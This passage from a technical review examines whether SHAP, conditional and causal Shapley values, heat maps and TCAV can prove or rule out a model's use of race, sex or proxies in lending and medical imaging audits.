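Categories cause a further problem when software turns them into several yes/no columns. If a model has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", the score for smoking is split between them. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add up the columns' scores to get the total for race. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the whole category as one input, because filling in the columns separately can create records of people who belong to several categories or to none.

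### Running the same explanation twice

In their main experiment, Hwang, Lee and colleagues explained the same decisions by the same model five times, each time with a different random seed. This gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each decision. Each explanation used 100 randomly chosen background cases, a number common in SHAP tutorials. They used four datasets: incomes in Virginia, diabetes diagnoses, a small German credit dataset, and Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments.

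The instability was greatest on the Give Me Some Credit data. For FT-Transformer, a neural network, the two explanations in a pair disagreed about the most important input 42.9 percent of the time. Choosing more representative background cases reduced this to 32.0 percent. On the German credit and diabetes data, the input that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97 percent of runs. Rankings could be unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

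The scores changed much less than their order. When several inputs have nearly equal scores, a small change can move a different one to the top. This reordering matters more to an applicant who receives a list of main reasons than to an auditor who only wants to know whether a forbidden input's score is clearly different from zero.

The random choice of background cases explains the disagreements on Give Me Some Credit. The data have ten inputs, which can form 1,024 groups, and the software evaluated every group in each run, so each explanation was correct for its own 100 background cases.

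In the lending model, such a sample can produce a false zero. Suppose only 1 percent of the population are non-members with long files. The refused applicant's score for membership depends entirely on how many of them are in the sample. A random sample of 100 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of containing none, in which case the score is exactly zero. A sample of 1,000 would almost always contain some, but the average score would still be only −0.002, even though membership lowers this applicant's output by 0.2.

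Hwang, Lee and colleagues used a clustering method called K-means to summarise the population as 100 typical cases, which made the scores vary much less between runs than they did with random samples. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the K-means scores were about three to eight times further from the scores for the full background data than the random-sample scores were. Consistency between runs is therefore not evidence that scores are close to what the full data would give.

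### Retraining and interchangeable columns

Retraining can change the scores because it can change the model. Suppose a lender's data include a column for sex and another for title, Mr or Ms, which agree for almost everyone. A model can use either column with nearly the same accuracy. One version might lower the output by 0.1 for women and ignore the title, while the next lowers it by 0.1 for the title Ms and ignores sex. When a woman with the title Ms is compared with a man with the title Mr, sex scores −0.1 in the first version and zero in the second. Each score is correct for its version, although both versions give nearly all applicants the same output.

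How strongly a model favours one of two near-duplicate columns depends on the training method. Lasso regression, which pushes coefficients towards zero, tends to keep one and drop the other, while random forests tend to use both about equally. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) also analyses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. Its theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the model will use the favoured column about 5.3 times as often as the other. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

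Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of inputs can meet three requirements at once if two versions of a model rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders:

- *Faithful*: if one input has a higher score than another in a given version, it also ranks higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every version.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one input of every pair above the other. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

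The proof is by contradiction. Suppose sex scores higher than title in version 1 and lower in version 2. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say sex. A stable ranking must then put sex first for version 2 as well, but a faithful ranking must put title first there.

The theorem is correct, and Caraker and colleagues checked it by computer. It differs from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe that theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP and integrated gradients do.

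To see how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked the two inputs in each pair with a correlation above 0.5 by mean absolute SHAP score. In 52 datasets, or 68 percent, at least one pair had its less common order in more than 10 percent of the models.

Their introduction describes this result as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey did not measure that. It counted a dataset even if the only unstable pair consisted of two unimportant inputs. Datasets with more inputs also have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 percent for the rest. The survey is good evidence that some part of a ranking often changes after retraining, but not that the main finding usually does.

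### Are audits coin flips?

Caraker and colleagues conclude that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination is a coin flip when the proxy is correlated with another permitted input of similar importance. If the two inputs are exactly interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank higher after training, so their order in the audit is random.

But the theorem about audits is too broad as stated. Its condition allows the average scores of the two inputs to differ by as much as the typical variation between training runs. At that limit, if the variation follows a bell curve, the input with the higher average ranks higher about 84 percent of the time, not 50. The proof relies on an earlier result for interchangeable inputs, which doesn't cover this case.

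Their simulations also show that reversals can disappear when the inputs have different effects. The table gives the percentage of reversals for several differences in true effect.

| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

(A second simulation in the same paper found no reversals at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, where this table has 48 percent, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.)

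A more basic problem is that the theorem is about rankings across retrained models, whereas an audit often concerns one deployed model. Caraker and colleagues describe a lending model in which zip code, a possible proxy for race, ranks third after one training run and eighth after another. They say the audit's conclusion depends on the random seed rather than on how much the model actually relies on the protected attribute. But retraining produces a different model and doesn't change whether the first one depends on zip code. The two models may rely on it to different degrees, so both audits can be right.

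Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which they say reduces reversals to below 1 percent. The average is useful for describing what a training procedure tends to produce, but it can be misleading about the deployed model. If half the retrained models use sex and half use title, both inputs have an average score of −0.05, although the deployed model uses only one of them. To learn about the deployed model, an auditor has to test it directly and repeat the test after every retraining.

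## What do scores mean when forbidden information is correlated with permitted inputs?

When forbidden information is correlated with permitted inputs, the meaning of a score depends on how the attribution method fills in absent inputs. If the method disregards the correlation, an input that the model ignores scores zero, even when a permitted input gives the model the same information. If the method accounts for the correlation, an ignored input can get a large score, so a nonzero score no longer proves that the model uses the input. With either method, a forbidden attribute can score zero for everyone even though the output reveals it exactly.

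### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has reached pension age (*a*) and whether they receive a state pension (*b*). In the data, everyone of pension age receives a pension and nobody else does, so *a* and *b* are always equal. Half the applicants have *a* = *b* = 1. The model returns *b* and ignores *a*.

For an applicant with both inputs at 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the scores must add up to ½. Interventional scores do not account for the link between the inputs, so fixing *a* at 1 leaves the average output at ½, because *b* is still averaged over the whole population. Fixing *b* at 1 raises the average output to 1. Whichever input is fixed first, *a* adds nothing and *b* adds ½.

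A *conditional* score fills in absent inputs with values typical for the present ones. Because *b* must be 1 whenever *a* is 1, fixing *a* alone raises the average output from ½ to 1. The first input added therefore contributes ½ and the second contributes nothing, so each scores ¼ when averaged over both orders.

| Model returns | Depends on *a*? | Interventional scores of *a* and *b* | Conditional scores of *a* and *b* |
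|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | no | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| *a* | yes | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| (*a* + *b*)/2 | yes | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

Conditional scores use only the model's outputs for cases that occur in the population, so two models that agree on all those cases have the same conditional scores. Interventional scores also use the outputs for people with only one of the two traits. For someone who reaches pension age but delays claiming, the first model would return 0 and the second would return 1.

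The interventional score of zero in the first row is correct, since the model doesn't depend on *a*. But the model outputs 1 for everyone of pension age and 0 for everyone else, so its output reveals *a* exactly. An auditor who took the zero to mean that the output carries no information about age would be wrong.

In the two-input lending model, conditional scores can even appear to detect the model's use of membership. Suppose again that every group member who has applied had a short credit file and every non-member a long one, in equal numbers, so the interventional score of membership is zero for every applicant. The conditional score is −0.025 for members and +0.025 for non-members. But a model that ignores membership and returns 0.6 for short files and 0.7 for long ones has the same conditional scores.

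### Why an unused input can score 11.25

Conditional scores satisfy the Dummy axiom only with respect to the group values *v*, not the model *f*, and learning *a* does change *v*.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the failure is large. Their model returns *y*² and ignores the other input, *x*. In nearly all cases, *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both inputs are 5 and the output is 25. Since *y* is always 5 when *x* is 5, fixing *x* alone at 5 raises the conditional average from 2.5 to 25. Each input is credited with half of the 22.5 increase, so *x* scores 11.25 even though the model ignores it.

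Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts how diabetes will progress, trained on data from 442 patients. Of its ten inputs, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven, including age and sex, still got nonzero conditional scores, whereas baseline Shapley gave them zero. An auditor relying on conditional scores would have wrongly concluded that the model used sex.

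The inputs don't have to be nearly identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, worked out the scores for a linear model with two standardised inputs whose correlation is ρ. If the model is *f* = β₀ + β₂*x*₂, the conditional score of the unused input is

φ₁ = ½ρβ₂x₁.

With a correlation of 0.4, a coefficient of 0.5 and *x*₁ = 1, the unused input scores 0.1.

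Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. The simplest method fixes an input at a patient's value by averaging the outputs for all patients in the data who share that value. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, the only match is that patient. Whichever input is fixed first then gets the whole difference between the patient's output and the average output, so averaging over all orders gives each of ten inputs a tenth of it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would therefore give sex the same score as body mass index. Treating similar values as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

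A nonzero conditional score for *a* proves that, for at least one group of other inputs, learning *a* as well changes the expected output. The output therefore carries information about *a*, at least for someone who already knows the inputs in that group. A zero proves much less, because conditional scores equal interventional ones when inputs are independent and so can cancel in the same way. A conditional score can thus be zero when the model depends on *a*, and it can also be nonzero when the model does not.

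### The dispute over the two kinds of score

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by drawing the absent inputs independently of the present ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was the right definition, and that better estimates of the conditional averages would make SHAP worse.

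Their argument separates an applicant's real traits from the values the program receives. Getting older may bring a pension, but typing a higher age into the program does not change the pension field. The way to learn what the age field does is therefore to change it while the other fields keep their usual distribution, as interventional scores do. The argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output, so it doesn't require knowing how age and pensions are related in the world.

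Rozenfeld reached the same conclusion differently, by showing that with two inputs, the conditional score is the average of two causal scores. One would be appropriate if the first input caused the second, and the other if the second caused the first. Conditional scores therefore treat a correlation as causation in both directions.

The argument for conditional scores is that interventional scores are computed by querying the model about people who don't exist. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, attribute this objection to Frye and colleagues, and Rozenfeld agrees that the problem is real. According to Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, Aas and colleagues likewise argued that interventional scores can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated.

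This objection has some force in an audit, because a developer can make interventional scores zero by choosing the model's outputs for input combinations that never occur, as in the ring-shaped example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Conditional scores, if computed exactly, can't be manipulated this way because they don't depend on those outputs. For the same reason, they can't show how the model would treat the first real applicant with a new combination.

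Chen and colleagues argue that each kind of score suits a different purpose. A borrower who was refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the scores should be interventional, or "true to the model". A biologist who uses a model to find genes that affect a disease wants to know about the disease, so the scores should be conditional, or "true to the data".

They tested the lending case on data from the loan site LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by score, and set the inputs to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. However, this result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional score is βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average. That is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the input is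 set to its average. The experiment illustrates what interventional scores measure, but it isn't independent evidence that they are better.

Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because a gene that the model ignored could still get credit for its correlation with one that the model used. Giving credit to ignored genes helps when choosing genes for the next experiment, but it makes conditional scores unreliable evidence that a particular model used a forbidden input.

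Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditional scores could help detect hidden bias, because one can compute them for attributes that the model never receives. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, it got a substantial score, even though the model never received it. An auditor could add race in the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also identify inputs that stand in for a missing attribute.

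The drawback is that adding body mass index lowered the other features' scores. In the pension example, suppose the lender adds eight more columns that always equal *a* and *b*, and the model ignores them all. The conditional scores of *a* and *b* fall from 0.25 each to 0.05, and each new column also gets 0.05. A lender could therefore make any single score look negligible by adding redundant columns to the explanation. This doesn't work with interventional scores, because an ignored column scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

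According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues see the existence of two rival versions as an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values to explain models, a more pessimistic view than either side's. This seems too strong for detecting dependence, since a nonzero interventional score, computed exactly, still proves that the model depends on the feature. It is closer to the truth for certifying the absence of dependence, since either kind of score can be zero even when the model depends on the feature.

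Researchers still haven't settled the dispute. In 2025, Bhattacharjee and colleagues based their guarantee for discarding features on interventional scores, while Enouen and Liu based their defence of SHAP on conditional ones. In 2026, Borgonovo and colleagues argued for changing inputs only to plausible values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a reported Shapley value is "an underdetermined quantity" unless the researcher says how absent inputs are filled in. An auditor asked whether a model depends on an input should use interventional scores, because the question is what happens when only that input changes.

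### When the forbidden attribute is not an input

Many lenders don't give their models race or sex. The attribute then has no interventional score, or a score of zero if someone includes it as an unused column. That zero is correct but only confirms that the model doesn't receive the attribute, which was already known. The model could still use a proxy for it. In redlining, for example, some American banks refused loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, and so to certain racial groups.

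Removing a column can make the model rely more on proxies. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show this with a model of loan interest rates. Suppose that loan officers have set rates according to

y = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where *x*₁ is the applicant's salary relative to the average and *z* encodes race, with positive values for White applicants. The officers paid no attention to the zip code, *x*₂, but it has a correlation of *r* with race. (Salary is unrelated to both, and all three variables are standardised.) A linear model trained on these decisions with all three inputs learns the officers' rule. Without the race column, it learns

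ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂.

The officers' decisions still differ by race, and zip code is now the best available predictor of that difference. Training therefore gives zip code a weight it did not have before.

Let *z* be +1 for White applicants and −1 for the others, with equal numbers of each. The two groups' average rates differ by 2 points under the officers' rule and by 2*r*² points in the model without race. Removing the race column reduces the difference to 0.72 points if the correlation *r* is 0.6, but only to 1.62 points if it is 0.9. White residents of the disfavoured areas now pay more as well.

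In simulations with a yes/no outcome, Grabowicz and colleagues raised the correlation between a permitted input and the protected attribute from 0 to 1. When they trained the model without the protected attribute, the permitted input's average SHAP score grew with the correlation. An auditor with only the final model would see a sizeable score for the permitted input and none for the protected attribute.

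The scores don't show why the model uses zip code. Suppose a second lender has good evidence that zip code itself predicts the cost of a loan, and its model has the same formula and the same weight on zip code. The two models return identical outputs for every applicant, so their scores are identical too. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the training data, including race. If the auditor retrains each model with race as an extra input, the weight on zip code should fall to zero for the first lender and stay the same for the second. This comparison shows how each model came to use zip code, but it doesn't change what either deployed model does.

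Grabowicz and colleagues use the same idea as a remedy. They train the model with race, then average its output for each applicant over the racial distribution of the population. In the interest-rate example, *z* averages zero, so this gives β₀ − *x*₁, with no weight on zip code. In their simulations, this also led to smaller differences in outcomes between groups than removing the race column did. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts the relationship between the inputs and the decisions. If past discrimination has also lowered some applicants' salaries, the lender has to correct the salaries first.

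A high score for a proxy can also come from an attempt to make the model fairer. In another simulation by Grabowicz and colleagues, the outcome depended on only one permitted input, *x*₂, which was correlated with the protected attribute. A second input, *x*₁, had no effect on the outcome, but models trained with some methods that restrict differences between groups came to rely on it as its correlation with the attribute increased. Relying on *x*₁ let these models use *x*₂ more without violating the restriction, so the score of *x*₁ reflected a correction rather than discrimination inherited from past decisions.

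### Scores that need a causal graph

If race affects where people live, and where they live affects their loan terms, one might want race to get some of the credit even though the model never receives it. Heskes and colleagues designed *causal Shapley values* for this purpose. Their method also fixes some inputs and averages over the rest, but it treats fixing an input as changing that variable in the world, not just changing the value given to the program. Setting an input therefore changes everything it causes and leaves its own causes alone. Calculating these effects requires the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which.

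Heskes and colleagues use a model that ignores *x*₁ and returns β*x*₂ to show how much the score depends on the graph. Both inputs have mean zero, and the expected value of *x*₂ given *x*₁ is α*x*₁. The table gives the score of the ignored input for α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and *x*₁ = 1.

| Why the inputs are correlated | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ affects *x*₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
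| *x*₂ affects *x*₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A third factor affects both | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The data look the same in all four rows, so the auditor can't use them to determine which causal score is right. Suppose *x*₁ is race and *x*₂ describes the neighbourhood. An auditor who believes that landlords' discrimination determines where people live will report a score of 0.1, while a lender who attributes both race and neighbourhood to family background will report zero. They agree about the model and the data, and disagree only about how race and neighbourhood are causally related. The auditor may well have the better evidence on that question, but a causal score is only as credible as the causal graph used to compute it.

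Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from changing the input while the distribution of the other inputs stays the same, and the indirect effect comes from the resulting changes in those inputs. An input the model doesn't use has zero direct effect whatever the causal graph, so a nonzero direct effect proves that the model depends on the input. An indirect effect indicates that the attribute influences the output through a proxy. Cancellation can make either effect zero even when the dependence or influence exists.

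Frye and colleagues proposed a different way to use causal knowledge, *asymmetric* Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. Heskes and colleagues criticise this approach using a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1, the same rule the lender uses in the two-input example. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, each input's ordinary Shapley value for the decision is ¼ when the lender approves and −¼ when it refuses.

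Suppose an auditor reasonably assumes that people belong to the group before they build up a credit file. The asymmetric score then uses only the order that puts membership first. Since the lender approves half the members and half the non-members, fixing membership first leaves the approval rate at 50 percent. Membership's score is therefore zero for every possible applicant, although changing membership alone would reverse every decision. The guarantee for zeros over the extended support covers ordinary Shapley values, so it doesn't apply here.

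### Predicting the attribute from the scores

Checking only the protected attribute's own score can fail even when the attribute is in the data and the auditor checks both kinds of score. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which *x*₁ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often and the protected attribute is its square, *Z* = *x*₂ = *x*₁². A linear model uses *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. In the simplest version, it returns *x*₁.

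The attribute's interventional score is zero because the model does not use it. The conditional score is also zero, because learning that *Z* is 4 leaves *x*₁ equally likely to be −2 or 2, so the expected output stays at zero, and once *x*₁ is known, *Z* adds nothing. Both scores are zero for everyone, even though squaring the model's output recovers the protected attribute.

Mougan and colleagues therefore look at the scores of the other inputs. They define *equal treatment* as the requirement that the scores, taken together, carry no information about the protected attribute. Their test works as follows:

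1. Compute the scores of all inputs except the protected attribute for a set of people whose group is known.
2. Train a second model, the *inspector*, to predict each person's group from these scores.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on new people, and test whether it is higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Completeness means that the model's output is the sum of all the input scores, plus a constant. Under equal treatment, these scores together carry no information about the attribute, so the output carries none either.

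Checking each input's scores separately would not be enough. Mougan and colleagues show this with the model *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, where each input is the result of a fair coin toss and the protected group is everyone whose two tosses agree. Neither input's score alone gives any information about whether someone is in the group, but the two scores together reveal it. The output also reveals it, since it is zero for members of the group and nonzero for everyone else.

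In simulations, the inspector could distinguish a model that used a proxy from one that had access to it but didn't use it. Mougan and colleagues gave their models three inputs, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with that correlation when the outcome depended on the proxy, and stayed near 0.5 when it didn't. An inspector trained on the raw inputs instead of the scores gave a false positive in the second case.

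They then applied the test to census data from California, with race as the protected attribute. For models that predict income, the inspector's AUC was 0.501 when they assigned people to groups at random, and between 0.598 and 0.795 for real pairs of groups. Ferrara reports these figures in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis that includes the paper. For some of the pairs, the table compares inspectors given the scores with inspectors given only the model's output.

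| What the model predicts | Groups compared | AUC from scores | AUC from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Travel time to work | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Staying at the same address | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last three rows, the output contains almost no information about the group, but the scores contain a good deal. Mougan and colleagues interpret such results as unequal treatment that a comparison of outputs would miss. Another explanation is that the groups differ in the inputs the model uses, and these differences roughly cancel out in the output.

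Suppose a lender gives one point for savings and one for a regular salary. All members have savings but no salary, and all non-members have a salary but no savings, so everyone gets one point. If the groups are equal in size, a member's attribution scores are +½ for savings and −½ for salary, and a non-member's are the reverse, so the inspector correctly identifies everyone's group from the scores. But the lender gives each point to anyone who qualifies, whatever their group.

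The same holds for any linear model with interventional scores. Each score is the input's difference from its average multiplied by a fixed coefficient, so the inspector effectively receives the inputs that the model uses. It will succeed whenever those inputs differ detectably between groups, even if they are entirely legitimate. A high AUC is good evidence that the model uses inputs that carry information about the attribute, but the test can't determine whether this amounts to unequal treatment.

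Mougan and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the inspector saw interventional or conditional scores. With linear models for income, the AUCs were 0.736438 and 0.736439. This is reassuring for those models but not in general, because conditional scores can give the inspector information that the model doesn't use. Suppose *x*₁ and group membership *Z* are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second input is their sum, *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *Z*, and the model returns *x*₁. Its conditional scores are:

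| *x*₁ | *Z* | *x*₂ | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | −¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −½ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +¼ | +¼ |

Each row has different scores, so a suitable inspector can identify every member, although neither the model nor its output is related to membership. With interventional scores, *x*₂ scores zero and *x*₁ scores −½ or +½ equally often in both groups, so the inspector can only guess.

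### When the inspector fails

An AUC near 0.5 shows that a particular inspector could not predict the attribute from the scores, though a better one might have. Ferrara reports results for seven types of inspector applied to the same income model, including a single decision tree with an AUC of 0.634 and a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.821. Ferrara notes that weak inspectors are less likely to detect a violation and recommends using the inspectors with the best AUC.

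However, the type of inspector that works best on one model can fail completely on another. If all four kinds of applicant in the two-input lending example are equally common, the score of *b* is 0 for every group member and either −0.1 or +0.1 for every non-member. A logistic regression can only rank applicants by score, in ascending or descending order. Half the non-members then rank above the members and half below, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. A decision tree can identify every member by checking whether the score is close to zero.

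Sometimes no inspector can detect direct use of the attribute, because the test leaves out the attribute's own score. Suppose a lender's model is 0.4 + 0.3*b* − 0.2*a*, and membership (*a*) is unrelated to file length (*b*). The score of *b* then depends only on file length, so it does not reflect the 0.2 that every member loses. The definition of equal treatment covers all the scores, so this model would violate it. An auditor whose data include the attribute as an input should therefore also check the attribute's score.

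Even a perfect inspector that has every score can miss dependence on membership. Suppose the auditor of the two-input lending model explains the lender's decisions instead of the model's outputs. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, every approved applicant has scores of ¼ and ¼, and every refused applicant has scores of −¼ and −¼. The scores therefore depend only on the decision, which carries no information about membership here. The decisions satisfy the definition of equal treatment exactly, even though every one of them depends on membership.

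## Can attribution rule out the use of a forbidden concept in images or text?

No, because attribution scores individual pixels or words, and a forbidden concept such as a patient's race or an applicant's sex is not a single pixel or word, so it has no score of its own. The Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any pixel or word that the model ignores, but it doesn't require any particular score to be zero when the model ignores the concept.

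A two-pixel image shows the problem. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the forbidden concept is an edge, which is present when the pixels differ. One model returns the difference between the two brightnesses, so it responds only to edges. Another returns only the left pixel's brightness. For an image with a white left pixel and a black right pixel, and an all-black baseline, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both give the left pixel 1 and the right pixel 0 for either model. The score of 1 proves that both models depend on the left pixel, but it can't show which of them responds to edges.

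Attribution works better when the concept is confined to one part of the input, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. The auditor can then treat that part as a single input, and a nonzero score proves that the model depends on what it contains. A zero score has the same weaknesses as a zero for a column in a table.

### Heat maps and planted signals

A heat map shows the attribution scores of an image's pixels as colours. Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps mostly in the favourable case, where the signal occupies its own part of the image, and found both misses and false alarms. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

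To check whether a network had learned the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classified the network as relying on the signal if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the class associated with it, and as clean if fewer than 10 percent switched for every signal and class.

For a network that relies on the tag, the ideal heat map highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the actual maps resembled this ideal, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives their results for integrated gradients on images that contain the tag.

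| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, a highlighted tag is almost no evidence of whether the network relies on it. This doesn't contradict the Dummy axiom, because a clean network can still depend slightly on the pixels where the tag is. The scores may be correct for those pixels and still mislead someone who wants to know whether the tag determines the network's answer.

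Heat maps did worse with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, like the edge in the two-pixel image, so a map has no obvious set of pixels to highlight.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one, where a heat map has no tag to highlight. On such images, the maps of clean and tag-reliant networks were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39 for integrated gradients), but the differences wouldn't make anyone think of a tag.

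Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. When the model relied on a planted signal, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw heat maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. Only people who received both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

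*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may help to detect unknown signals. Even if they do, these methods would help an auditor find a shortcut but wouldn't show that a model has none.

### Race in an X-ray

Race in medical images is a much harder case, because nobody can say where in the image it is. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally can't do this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build combined gave at most 0.65, so these don't explain the result.

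Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the information by removing parts of the image:

- Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.
- Covering the areas that heat maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above.
- Filtering out everything except fine detail left images that radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays, and the networks still predicted race well.

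A pneumonia model has to use the pixels that show the lungs, and those pixels also carry information about race. Its heat map could highlight the lungs whether or not race affects the output, so an auditor couldn't tell from the map whether the model was using race.

The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and apparently from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

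Gichoya and colleagues concluded that medical models can predict race and "appear to make use of this capability". Their experiments don't establish this use, which they inferred from unequal performance found in earlier studies. Performance can be unequal for other reasons. A heat map can show that a model uses a concept when the concept occupies its own area of the image, but when the concept is spread across the image, the map can't show whether the model uses it. To learn more, researchers had to look inside the network.

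### Directions inside the network

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers in a layer are its *activations*, and together they can represent a concept that no pixel does. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for scoring such concepts, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, it works like this:

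1. Collect images with stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The *concept activation vector* *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the stripes.
4. For each zebra image *x*, calculate how the network's output for "zebra" responds to a tiny step in that direction:

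S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where *h*(*x*) stands for the activations and *g* for the rest of the network, from that layer to the output.

5. Count the positive responses:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

Any collection of images produces a vector, which may be meaningless. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. An auditor could use X-rays of Black patients in place of the striped images.

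A TCAV score of 0.5 doesn't show that the concept plays no role. If we treat the two inputs of the lending model as a layer and group membership as the direction *v*, a small step towards membership changes the output at a rate of 0.2 − 0.4*b*, which is +0.2 for short credit files and −0.2 for long ones. If half the applicants have long files, the score is exactly 0.5, the value expected for a meaningless concept. Conversely, a concept that raises every output by a negligible amount gets the highest possible score, 1, because TCAV uses only the sign of each change.

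The vector *v* may also not represent the intended concept. To test this, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a classifier to detect horses from a network's activations, then collected 50 images without horses that it had wrongly labelled as horses. They trained a second classifier to detect those images, so it never saw a horse during training. Over 148 concepts, such classifiers detected the original concept with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the normal ones and 50 percent for guessing. Much of what a concept vector detects may therefore be scenery that often appears with the concept.

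According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), if the vectors for two concepts overlap, the TCAV score for one includes the effect of the other. A vector for race might also capture body build or the type of scanner, and then an auditor could not tell from a high score which of the three mattered.

In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it had trouble detecting the blur. A significant TCAV score is thus reasonable evidence that the output responds to a direction. It is also evidence that the network uses the concept, but only if that direction contains little else. TCAV can't show that the network doesn't use the concept, at least not under assumptions an auditor could easily check, because positive and negative responses can cancel out and the concept may also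 be present in other directions.

### Information that is present and information that is used

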